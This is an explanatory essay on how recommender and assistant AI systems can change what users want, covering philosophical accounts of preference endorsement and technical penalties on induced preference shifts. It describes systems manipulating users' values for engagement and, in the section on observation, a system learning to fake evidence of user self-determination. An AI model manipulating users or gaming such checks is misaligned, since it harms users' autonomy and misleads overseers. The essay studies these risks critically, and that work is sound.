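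Frankfurt's critics, including the philosopher Gary Watson, asked why a desire about desires should have more authority than any other desire. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, the regress never ends, and if it doesn't, it is unclear why the original desire needed backing. Frankfurt answered that people can reasonably stop once they have no wish to reconsider, as someone checking a sum stops once they see no reason to doubt the result. This describes fairly how reflection ends, but a system that can change what people want may also be able to make them content with it. A recommender is one outside source of people's ends. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Nudging for changing selves* that the ends people use to choose their other ends must at some point come from outside, for instance from their families or the media they consume.

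Second-order preferences, which are preferences about preferences, can change along with first-order ones. In Voorhoeve's example, Paul, a struggling artist, doesn't want a banker's tastes, and Rob, a banker, doesn't want an artist's. If business school turned Paul into someone like Rob, both orders of preference would change together, and he would endorse his new tastes as firmly as he had the old ones. Extended preferences can settle a conflict between earlier and later tastes only if they stay the same throughout, as they do for the hedonist who switches from fish to steak.

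A system could use this standard as a reason to change someone's deeper values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and commitments to abstract values. They propose that an AI system keep the total conflict between these layers below a fixed limit. In their example, someone works long hours to support their family and neglects it as a result, so they may need to revise the goal of earning more. But the conflict would also disappear if they stopped caring about their family. An assistant could likewise remove an unwilling addict's conflict by getting the addict to endorse the addiction. The measured conflict is zero whether the shallower preference or the deeper value changes, so other rules have to exclude the bad solution.

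### What a fully informed person would want

Someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. They want to drink it only because they are mistaken. Examples like this make it tempting to define what is good for people as what they would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well.

The philosopher Roderick Firth had proposed something similar for morality in 1952. On his view, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, is impartial and dispassionate, and is the same for everyone. Theories of personal good replace the observer with an improved version of the person whose good is being assessed. This idea goes back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

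Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that people repeatedly and vividly bring to mind every piece of information that would affect their desires. The information must come from accepted science, public evidence and logic, and nobody may add value judgements. Whatever people would still desire afterwards is rational for them to desire, and Brandt defines "good" as rational to desire in this sense.

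Knowing the facts doesn't settle how people should picture them. Someone deciding whether to watch clips every evening for a year could picture 365 cheerful evenings or the books they would leave unread. Both pictures may be accurate, but they may produce different desires. If a system chooses the pictures, it also has some control over which desires people still have after reflecting.

Brandt's use of repetition is also a problem. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, objects that he confuses conditioning with reasoning, and so separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. This matters for recommenders because a feed might also change its users through repeated, vivid exposure. Brandt allows only true and relevant information, which excludes Bob's conspiracy theories but would not exclude a feed that showed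 someone true stories about crime every morning until they wanted to move house.

In 1986, Peter Railton defined a person's good as what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want. The informed self acts as an adviser who takes the person's ignorance into account. A fully informed person would not want to look up film times, because they would already know them, but an ordinary person who wants to see a film has a good reason to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that this adviser can't reasonably want people to want something that it would be irrational for them to want. The adviser's recommendations are therefore limited by what it could reliably explain to them.

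More information would resolve many conflicts between earlier and later preferences, but not the one between A and B, since we assumed that both know the same things. Voorhoeve's example makes the same assumption. Following the philosopher Richard Arneson, Voorhoeve counts only the preferences that people would have after long, calm deliberation with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Paul the artist and Paul the banker still disagree even though both meet this condition.

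### One judge for very different lives

Connie Rosati and David Sobel doubted that a single adviser could have all the information these theories require. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper on full-information accounts, begins with her claim that what is good for people must connect with what they care about. For example, an adviser to someone who freely points out their friends' faults needs empathy to understand how the friends feel. But if that person has no empathy, they may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

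Rosati also argues that an adviser would have no basis for choosing between some lives. People can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming someone else. But normal people have to be a certain kind of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and a different kind to fully appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

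Sobel reached a similar conclusion by considering how an adviser would gather the information. His argument, as crazy88 and a co-author summarise it on the forum LessWrong, assumes that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, the recommendation may therefore depend on the order. Suppose an adviser tries a month of essays and a month of clips, and develops a lasting taste for whichever comes first. That adviser will recommend the one they started with, although both orders include the same two months.

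In the original example of essays and clips, the order in which an adviser tries them makes no difference, but the result is no better. Any adviser who has tried both will be B and will recommend clips. An adviser who has never watched a clip may still be A, but lacks the experience that full information was supposed to include. Requiring advisers to try everything therefore guarantees that they will recommend clips, even though B has learned nothing that A didn't know.

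Sobel considered having the adviser forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. He worried that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. He also pointed out that people change over time, so each person has many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. An adviser used to perfection might even judge an ordinary life not worth living, as we might judge our own life after severe brain damage if we compared it with what we had lost.

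These arguments are most convincing for lives that require very different characters. Nobody has to live through both a month at home and a month in hospital with the same illness to know that the month at home is better. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also suggests that her arguments apply only to theories that require knowledge of everything about the options. A theory could instead require only what the person is capable of knowing. It would then not need an adviser who can hold every possible life in mind at once, but it would also give up the hope that one adviser could settle every conflict between different versions of a person.

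### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, proposed a related standard for a very powerful AI. Under this standard, the AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It should follow these wishes only where they agree.

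Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, describes an AI that would act only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same thing if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and understood themselves perfectly. Such people might agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza topping.

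According to a comment under the LessWrong post, a program might begin by building a model that predicts a person's decisions. It would then separate what the person wants from what they believe, replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. In the bleach example, the corrected model would predict that the person asks for water. The commenter admits that human decisions are messy and that it is hard to extract a consistent set of wants from them.

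For the user of essays and clips, replacing the beliefs changes nothing, because neither A nor B is mistaken. The rest of the extrapolation has to start from someone, and A on day 1 may develop differently from B on day 3. Yudkowsky's definition includes the condition that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", but A and B may disagree about that too. Requiring agreement offers some protection, since an AI that acts only where extrapolated wishes converge might not take sides between them.

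The timing also helps, because the plan was to extrapolate people's wishes once and then act on the result, possibly by using it to set the goals of a more powerful system. If the AI extrapolates before it has influenced anyone, it can't improve its result by changing people first. But if earlier recommenders have already turned most people into B, the extrapolation starts from B.

crazy88 and the co-author argue that some of Sobel's objections do less damage here than they do to theories of what "good" means. Such a theory has to be right in every case, whereas an AI may only need a good enough guide to what people value. Their suggestion, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing in different ways. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote and trade votes. This gives a way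 to combine conflicting advice, and no one has to live several lives and forget them.

Each member still lacks the experience of other lives, and the objection that advisers might despise ordinary lives remains. The post also accepts that somebody has to select the members carefully, since a random selection could fill the parliament with mad members. Suppose the parliament only has to choose between showing clips and showing essays. Seven members who developed from B and three who developed from A might well vote for clips, while three from B and seven from A might vote for essays. Choosing the members therefore means choosing how much weight A and B get, which is the decision that idealisation was meant to avoid.

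*On the limits of idealized values* lists several other ways to idealise a person, including acquainting them vividly with the facts and removing their biases. A designer's choice between these methods could also change the outcome.

### As judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used a simpler kind of endorsement in their work on "nudges". A nudge makes a choice more likely by changing how the options appear, without removing any. For example, a cafeteria might list its healthier dishes first because people tend to choose what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

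Pettigrew interprets this as a hypothetical test. We imagine that, after the nudge, the person has unlimited time to think, all the relevant evidence, and no temptations or errors of reasoning. The nudge is acceptable if they would then approve of it. We should ask whether they would be glad that someone nudged them, not only glad of what they chose, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

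Applying the test requires a view about which ways of thinking are errors. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. They object because they care little about their retired self. The idealised saver may approve of the nudge if caring so little is irrational, but may not if it is rational. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the person's own view of rationality, though we may correct that view if it rests on misleading evidence.

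A harder problem arises when the nudge changes what people value. L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this objection in an early manuscript, which Pettigrew discusses. It concerns transformative experiences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines as those that radically change both what someone knows and what kind of person they are. For example, a government might nudge people who don't want children into adopting. If they come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, it passes the test, but they approve only because it changed their values.

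Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, call the test "indeterminate" in such cases, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. They suggest that a measure of welfare might decide between the options, although they see serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

Laws can also change people's preferences. Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, argues that giving people a legal right often makes them value it more, and makes those who didn't get it value it less. A law could give residents a right to clean air or give factories a right to pollute it. The residents would probably value clean air more under the first law than under the second. A government that judged either law only by the residents' later opinions would be relying on preferences that law had helped to form.

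### Asking both before and after

An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the nudge, which would rule out nudging the reluctant parent, who would object beforehand. Pettigrew uses two imaginary people deciding whether to adopt to show that this is still not enough. Each number in the table is how highly a version of the person rates a whole life.

| Version of the person | Happy parent: child-free life | Happy parent: life as a parent | Unhappy parent: child-free life | Unhappy parent: life as a parent |
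|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |

The unhappy parent prefers adopting both before and after doing it, so a nudge towards adoption passes the repaired test. But adopting gives them a life they rate at 12 instead of one they could have rated at 120. It would be better to remain child-free and slightly regret it.

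Pettigrew's own test keeps the requirement of approval at both times but changes what counts as approval. At each time, we rate each possible life by his weighted sum of the values of the selves who exist in that life. The nudge is legitimate only if the life it leads to scores higher both before and after. Suppose the present self gets a weight of three quarters and the future self gets one quarter:

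Unhappy parent, before adopting: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for the child-free life

Happy parent, before adopting: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for the child-free life

The ratings of the child-free life don't change if the person stays child-free, so its scores are the same whatever the weights. The nudge fails for the unhappy parent but passes for the happy parent, both beforehand and afterwards. If the new parent gives three quarters of the weight to their present self, life as a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 8 = 98.

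Pettigrew's test approves the kind of nudge that prompted the original objection. He accepts this because the person's future enthusiasm counts for something even before they adopt. But the future rating of 128 is so high that the nudge would pass unless the present self had about 97 per cent of the weight. Someone who really doesn't want children might find this hard to accept. A system could likewise make a nudge towards clips pass the test by making the user's future self enthusiastic enough to outweigh A.

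The test also requires information that companies may not have. Pettigrew suggests learning people's weights from what they say, their past choices, and the behaviour of others. Someone who says they can't recognise themselves in the parent they might become probably gives that future self little weight. But many people have never decided on any weights, even for saving towards a pension. In such cases, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would choose weights that support the nudge, both before and after it.

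Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for a government to go further and choose people's ends for them. He objects to giving an actor with so much power over people's lives the power to shape what they want. Some liberals say that people are autonomous as long as they endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. Pettigrew doesn't base his objection on autonomy in this sense, because the nudged parent may well meet that condition. He says his objection may also apply beyond governments, and a company whose feed reaches hundreds of millions of people is a plausible candidate. Such a company could easily collect evidence about what similar users have chosen, but its own recommendations may have influenced those choices.

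### The last version as judge

Later approval also appears in Kanwal and Tran's proposal for AI systems. Along with the limit on conflict between layers, they suggest a constraint called reflective endorsement. Let τ stand for everything that happens over a period, including how the person's preferences change, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. A policy is acceptable only if

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

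where D measures the person's dissatisfaction with what happened and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available change to the course of events.

The constraint would rule out a system that gave people what they wanted at the time but left them regretting it. But, as with final scoring, the system has helped to produce the person who judges it. The user is still A after four days of essays and is B after four days of clips, and neither A nor B would change anything. D is zero in both cases, so both plans pass however strict the limit is.

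Over ten days the result is worse. The user ends as B whatever the system does, and B's favourite plan is ten clips, which scores 90. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction, D, by how far a plan's score falls below 90. Then D is 0 for ten clips, 40 for the mixed plan of five essays and five clips, and 80 for ten essays. If the limit on D were 10, the system could show at most one essay. It would have to start showing clips almost at once to a user who is still A, because B will later wish it had.

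Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when the period ends, and mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer window. This would help if the window included the user before the change, but then A and B would both be judges and would disagree again. Kanwal and Tran also combine reflective endorsement with a separate limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences. In the clips example, reflective endorsement isn't enough on its own, so designers would have to rely on that limit.

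### What endorsement can still rule out

Disapproval is more informative than approval when a system has influenced the person giving it. If an app has changed someone's tastes over a month and they now say they are glad, the app may have produced the gladness too. If they say they wish they had never started, they have reached that view despite its influence. Accepting their verdict also doesn't require giving authority to their earlier preferences, because the change fails by their current standards.

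Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. A designer who required later approval would have a reason to stop the assistant from encouraging him. The same applies to someone a feed has turned into an unwilling addict, who now craves clips but wants to lose the craving.

Fuller information can expose other failures. Suppose Bob the conspiracy theorist enjoys his new material because he thinks it is true, and he cares about the truth. If he would lose interest after seeing reliable evidence, his new preference fails by a standard he still holds. Checking this only requires an adviser who can correct a particular mistake, not one who has lived every possible life, so Rosati's and Sobel's objections are weak here.

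Regret still needs to be interpreted with care. A pupil in the first difficult months of learning the piano may wish they had never begun, but be glad a year later that they did. Asking several times, and asking exactly what they regret, would help to distinguish a hard beginning from a change that has gone wrong.

However, B would pass all these checks. B likes clips, is content to like them, has no false beliefs about them and is glad to have found them, and A could say the same about essays.

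## Judging a preference by how it was changed

Bob wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories until a system shows him some, after which he always wants more. Carroll and colleagues use the same mathematics to describe a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired. Once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she will be tired and won't want it to.

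Both stories use these ratings:

| | Being left alone | Being influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before exposure, or Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob after exposure, or Diana when energised | −100 | 100 |

A rule that uses only these numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't protect Bob and also nudge Diana. Over three or more steps, real-time scoring influences both of them, while giving every version a veto influences neither.

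Carroll and colleagues judge exposing Bob undesirable but find nudging Diana hard to assess, since she may be right to want some peace. Few people would judge the two cases identically, so something besides the ratings must account for the difference. One could object that the ratings are incomplete, and that Bob and Diana would have given different numbers if asked about everything that matters. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could ask about everything in practice.

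Diana's new preference looks better than Bob's, because exercise is healthy and conspiracy theories are mostly false. The methods that changed their preferences may differ too, since Diana presumably chose to have a trainer, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. To find out whether the method matters in itself, we need cases in which people reach the same preference by different methods.

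### Three ways to come to love jazz

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on AI alignment, describes two people who come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that his friend, who loves jazz, hears something he is missing. He spends weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so an objection to Elsa's change but not to Daniel's must be about how the change happened.

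Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. Her criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. She offers this as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

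Ammann's third character, Finley, had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system showed Finley a stream of videos praising it. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either. The company wanted to make money, and its feed may have made it harder to stop watching. Ammann finds this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most of the preference changes that recommenders cause probably resemble Finley's, so Ammann's criterion gives the least clear answers in the cases designers most need to judge.

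### Working towards a value

It may seem impossible for Daniel to direct his own change of preference, because he can't go to concerts out of a love of jazz he doesn't have yet. The concerts are a waste of time by his old preferences and obviously worthwhile by his new ones.

The philosopher Agnes Callard, on whom Ammann draws, calls what Daniel is doing aspiration. Aspiring people act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel's inkling that jazz has something to offer is enough to get him to the next concert, where he may come to understand it a little better. Callard argues that this is a rational way to acquire a value. An assistant can also help Daniel do this without deciding whether his old or new preferences are right, because he is already trying to get from one to the other.

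An inkling can be wrong, however. Derek, the would-be poet, has longed to write for years but will hate it. His aspiration explains why the attempt is his own, but it doesn't show whether the attempt will turn out well.

### Wanting less because less is available

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to question whether satisfying people's wants is a good standard for social choices. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes costs him nothing, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he expected never to get them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. (Von Weizsäcker's "adaptive" preferences are a different idea.)

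The fox in the fable wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. A harder case is a fox who knows they are sweet but no longer wants them, so correcting his beliefs would not bring the desire back. Elster contrasted such a fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The fox and the Stoic may end up equally content without grapes. One explanation of the difference between them is that the fox's desires changed for reasons hidden from him, while the Stoic chose the change and knows why it happened.

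The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raise a related concern about poverty and oppression. People who have never had much may learn to want little, and they would then appear to be doing well in a survey of satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work and how readily they stand up for themselves. Leaving such preferences alone does not make them self-determined, so Kanwal and Tran think intervention may sometimes be needed to protect people's agency.

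But adapting to one's options is often sensible. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up chess and comes to love it has an adaptive preference too. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to decide whether it is one of these. The former runner's love of chess passes easily if they know why they took up the game and still think it worth caring about. The test is less reassuring when deprivation has also shaped the standards the person judges by, which is the usual problem with relying on the changed person's approval.

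*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* suggests a middle position. It accepts that an adaptive preference can be authoritative for the person who has it, but urges caution about the role of such preferences in politics. Suppose a council closes the only swimming pool and finds ten years later that hardly anyone wants to swim. The residents have no reason to force themselves to miss it, but the council can't cite their indifference as proof that closing the pool did no harm. Similarly, a company that had stopped recommending essays couldn't cite its users' indifference to essays as proof that the change did no harm.

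### Preventing a change

Ammann argues that AI systems can do wrong both by causing illegitimate changes in what people value and by preventing legitimate ones. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, her abstract for a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, she makes the same claim about whole societies.

It is less obvious that preventing a change is wrong. Ammann asks us to imagine a society that stops people from taking up any pursuit that might change their values. Most people would find it oppressive, even if it left everyone's existing preferences well satisfied. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

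A system can keep people's preferences from changing without forbidding anything. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which expressing a value explicitly, for example as a score, narrows people's attention to what the score measures. Students who chase grades may stop noticing whether they are curious. In Ammann's own example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it scores every hobby by what George already values, it will never suggest one that he would have to learn to value. He may like all its suggestions and never find out what he has missed.

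So a designer can't meet Ammann's standard just by building a system that doesn't change people's preferences. The system also has to let people like Daniel change their own preferences.

### Lessons, therapy and advertisements

A ten-year-old who hates mathematics doesn't know its value and can't leave the lesson. By Ammann's criterion, school is therefore a doubtful way to change people, yet hardly anybody thinks children should decide for themselves whether to learn to read. One could answer that lessons help children direct their own lives later. This is a good defence of teaching them to read, but it justifies the process by its result. It is also less convincing for the values that schools cultivate on purpose, such as the fairness, tolerance and self-control that Kanwal and Tran mention. Adult evening classes don't raise this problem, because the students chose to come and can leave.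 Ammann intends to use parenting and education to test and improve her account.

Therapy is usually an acceptable way to change a preference too, because a patient who wants to care less about other people's approval has asked for the change and can stop going. Antidepressants are harder to classify. They may alter what a patient cares about without passing through the patient's reasoning, and the patient can't know beforehand exactly what the change will be like. If consent at the start is enough, people don't have to direct the change itself. Some people with addictions may be unable either to ask for help or to stop. Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists deal with such cases by asking whether a person has the capacity to consent, and so distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness.

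Advertising presents the opposite problem, because people can ignore an advertisement but almost never ask for one. A single poster barely affects their control over what they want, but thousands of advertisements, selected by a company that knows what has worked on similar people, may weaken it even if each one is harmless. Ammann holds that when a company's algorithm steers the values of a whole population, the change is illegitimate because the people took no meaningful part in it. She judges Finley's case less harshly, though Finley could easily belong to that population. The difference may be one of degree, but she doesn't say how much steering is too much.

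### Which self determines the change

"Self-determination" is ambiguous when a person has several selves. Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) considers someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock, but knows that by 1:05 they will want to stay for thirty. At 12:59, they could install an app that logs them off after five minutes. Many philosophers think that taking away an option someone would have chosen reduces their autonomy. The app does this if the self at 1:05 is the one whose autonomy matters, but it may be a good example of autonomy if what matters is the autonomy of the whole person.

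As with other kinds of precommitment, siding with the whole person is easy when the temptation soon passes. By 1:31 the person again ranks thirty minutes last, and would be grateful for the app. But if A blocks clips for ten days, B will want them from day 6 and never return to A's view. A has determined what happens, but B can't redirect it, so the two parts of Ammann's criterion conflict. Pettigrew similarly worries that under resolute choice, the policy of sticking to one's original plan, someone who planned their whole life could never act on a new preference.

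Pettigrew finds the same difficulty in theories that call people autonomous if they endorse their preferences on reflection. Requiring people to endorse a preference while they have it means that a contented addict counts as autonomous, and requiring them to endorse it before they acquire it excludes many loving parents.

Pettigrew's last case shows most clearly what judging the process can add. As in the earlier case, a government influences a reluctant person to adopt a child they come to love, but this time it uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail instead of a nudge. The new parent is glad of the influence even after learning about these methods, yet the influence seems incompatible with autonomy. Pettigrew asks for a better test than later approval but doesn't propose one. Ammann's criterion at least counts this influence as objectionable, because people can't direct or stop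 an influence they don't know about.

A preference can deserve full weight even if it was acquired in the wrong way. The parent's love for the child matters as much as any other parent's, whatever the government did. If Elsa leaves the cult and still loves jazz, a music service should play her jazz. A preference can also have authority when its origin isn't self-determined. Pettigrew mentions people whose values change abruptly when they learn that they are seriously ill. They didn't choose the change and couldn't have stopped it, but nobody would tell them to go on living by their old values.

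Ammann's criterion is therefore more convincing as a limit on how others may change someone's preferences than as a test of which preferences to follow afterwards. If a company wrongly turns A into B, B still wants clips. Recommending clips lets the company profit from the wrong, but withholding them punishes the user. A fine would remove the profit while still letting B watch clips.

### Judging the process without judging the result

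Ammann's comparison works partly because nobody minds whether people love jazz. Suppose instead that Bob suspects the newspapers are hiding something and spends weeks reading conspiracy forums, free to stop at any time. His views changed through exactly the same process as Daniel's. Anyone who still objects must be objecting to the result or to the quality of the information on the forums.

We can also keep the method the same and vary the aim. Imagine two boarding schools with the same drills, praise for good behaviour and locked gates. One teaches children to be fair and the other teaches them to obey without question. Most people would object more strongly to the second school. They might say that unquestioning obedience leaves children less able to change course later. This objection relies on the value judgement that being able to change course is good, even though it sounds like a point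 about process. That judgement is less controversial than a view about exercise or jazz. Ammann defends it with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people design a society without knowing what place they will have in it. She thinks they would protect everyone's freedom to develop their values.

Judgements about results may also explain why people disagree about which version is the "true self". With social media, they tend to side with the person before the influence, who wants only five minutes, while some side with Diana after the influence. Both favoured versions want things most people already consider good for them.

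Deception is easier to identify without deciding which preferences are good. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint called epistemic integrity, which applies to any factual belief that affects what someone wants:

expected error in the belief at the next step ≤ error in the belief now

Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a burglary on their street is 2 per cent, when it is 1 per cent. A month of true burglary stories in their feed raises their estimate to 10 per cent, and they now want to move. Their error has grown from 1 percentage point to 9, so the feed has violated the constraint without showing anything false. A system that reinforced Bob's suspicions with false claims would violate it too. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is poor. The constraint covers only matters of fact, so it doesn't prevent a system from turning A into B, since neither of them is mistaken.

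### What a system could observe

A system has to infer beliefs and preferences from what people do and say, and its questions can change their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite a well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same.

Applying Ammann's criterion requires knowing whether a person could have stopped, which is still harder to observe. The viewing history for ten evenings of clips looks the same whether the viewer was happy to continue or felt unable to quit. A company could learn more by interrupting the feed for a few days and then asking people whether they want it back. If many said no but had never switched it off themselves, that would be a warning sign.

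A system rewarded for evidence of self-determination might learn to produce that evidence. By the third week, Finley is probably searching for jazz without prompting, and a log that started then would show an enthusiast pursuing an interest. A recommender could likewise lead users to press a "more like this" button and count each press as a request. The log has to go back to before the system had any influence, and for long-standing users no such log may exist.

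Companies can check their own side of the process more easily. They can record what a system showed people, whether it told them what it was doing, and how many steps people needed to leave. They can also check whether the system's objective creates an influence incentive, although this requires a model of how users change. These checks would readily expose subliminal messages, but would reveal much less about a feed of pleasant, accurate videos that was shown openly and was easy to close.

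Kanwal and Tran propose that a system give more weight to keeping a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. For most tastes, this could mean continuing to offer essays to someone who has started watching clips. That would be too late in the essays-and-clips example, where a single day of clips changes the user permanently. The system would have to ask before showing the first clip, and explain that clips would soon be all the user wanted.

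If A were curious and agreed, the system could start showing clips on day 1. If A refused, the system could show A essays until day 6 and then show B clips. This procedure needs no common scale and no weight for B's preferences. But A's answer might well depend on whether the system described the change as gaining a new pleasure or losing an old one.

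## Limiting how far a system may move preferences

Several engineering proposals limit how far a system may move people's preferences, without relying on A's answer or anyone else's. Each needs a baseline, a measure of distance from it, and a penalty or limit on that distance.

In the essays-and-clips example, the baseline is the user left alone, who is A until day 5 and B from day 6. We can measure a plan's distance from this baseline by counting the days on which the user is a different version. Showing ten clips makes the user B on days 2 to 5, so that plan has a distance of 4. It scores 85 under real-time scoring, while five essays followed by five clips score 75 with a distance of 0. If the designer subtracts 3 points for each day of distance, the ten-clip plan scores 73, which is below the mixed plan's 75. If the designer instead sets a hard limit of two days of distance, the system's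 best plan is to start showing clips on day 3, which scores 79 and uses the full two days.

### A penalty tested on simulated users

A real designer has to estimate preferences from behaviour, without a table of A's and B's ratings. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up to check their estimates.

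Each user's preferences and each item of content are represented as directions on a circle. The user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees. At each step the recommender offers a mix of content and the user picks an item, and they are more likely to pick one they like. Their preferences then tend to shift towards ones that would make them more satisfied with the content they expect to see.

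The simulation also has two attractor points, at 80 and 270 degrees. Users choose less randomly near these points, especially near 270, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. Carroll and colleagues added the points to give a long-horizon system an incentive to move users' preferences. The experiment therefore can't show how often real platforms have such an incentive.

To estimate preferences, the researchers assumed that they knew the rule linking preferences to choices, but not how preferences change. They trained a neural network on 7,500 histories, each recording ten steps of what a user saw and picked. The network predicts the user's next preferences, the rule turns this prediction into a predicted choice, and training corrects the network when the user chose something else. Once trained, the network can take its own predicted choices as input and simulate how preferences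 would develop under a recommender that nobody has yet deployed. Its estimates were almost as good as an exact calculation based on knowledge of how the users worked, even when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong.

The baseline was a recommender that picks content at random. Carroll and colleagues would have liked to know how people's preferences would develop if people could see and consider everything available. They used random content as a rough substitute because it at least removes the system's power to select.

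Their distance measure takes the items that a user picked and compares two scores for them, one by the preferences the system produced and one by the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. The difference is the distance. They measured distance from the user's initial preferences in the same way. With these measures, subtracting a penalty for distance is equivalent to adding up real-time, initial and baseline-path scoring, and they gave the three equal weight. These are the total scores:

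| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By initial preferences | By baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving users towards one attractor point, while random content let them drift towards the other. An item at 270 degrees scores 1 with a user at the same angle, but about −0.77 with one still at 130 and −0.98 with one at 80, so the same picks could score 7.49 by one set of preferences and less than zero by the other two. The penalty kept users much closer to both comparison points but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

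The higher scores in the last two columns are expected because the penalised system was trained to raise them. They show that the penalty works as a training target and roughly what is lost by using it in this simulation. They don't show that users are better off at 130 degrees than at 270. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will also penalise harmless changes.

Scoring the recommenders with the network's estimates instead of the true preferences left their ranking unchanged but overrated the unpenalised long-horizon system. Its estimated scores were 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by baseline preferences, when the true scores were both negative. A company that compared several systems would still have picked the right one, but a company that tested only this system and required a score above zero would have approved it.

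### Giving the system no credit for changing people

Shortening the horizon is a simpler precaution, but the short-horizon system in the table also changed its users' preferences, and even a one-step horizon can reward clickbait. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long horizon and removes only the reward that a system gets by changing people.

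"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Users' preferences are one of the paper's main examples. To evaluate a recommendation, the system first predicts how the user's preferences would develop if it took a default action instead. It then predicts the recommendation's other effects and scores them by those predicted preferences.

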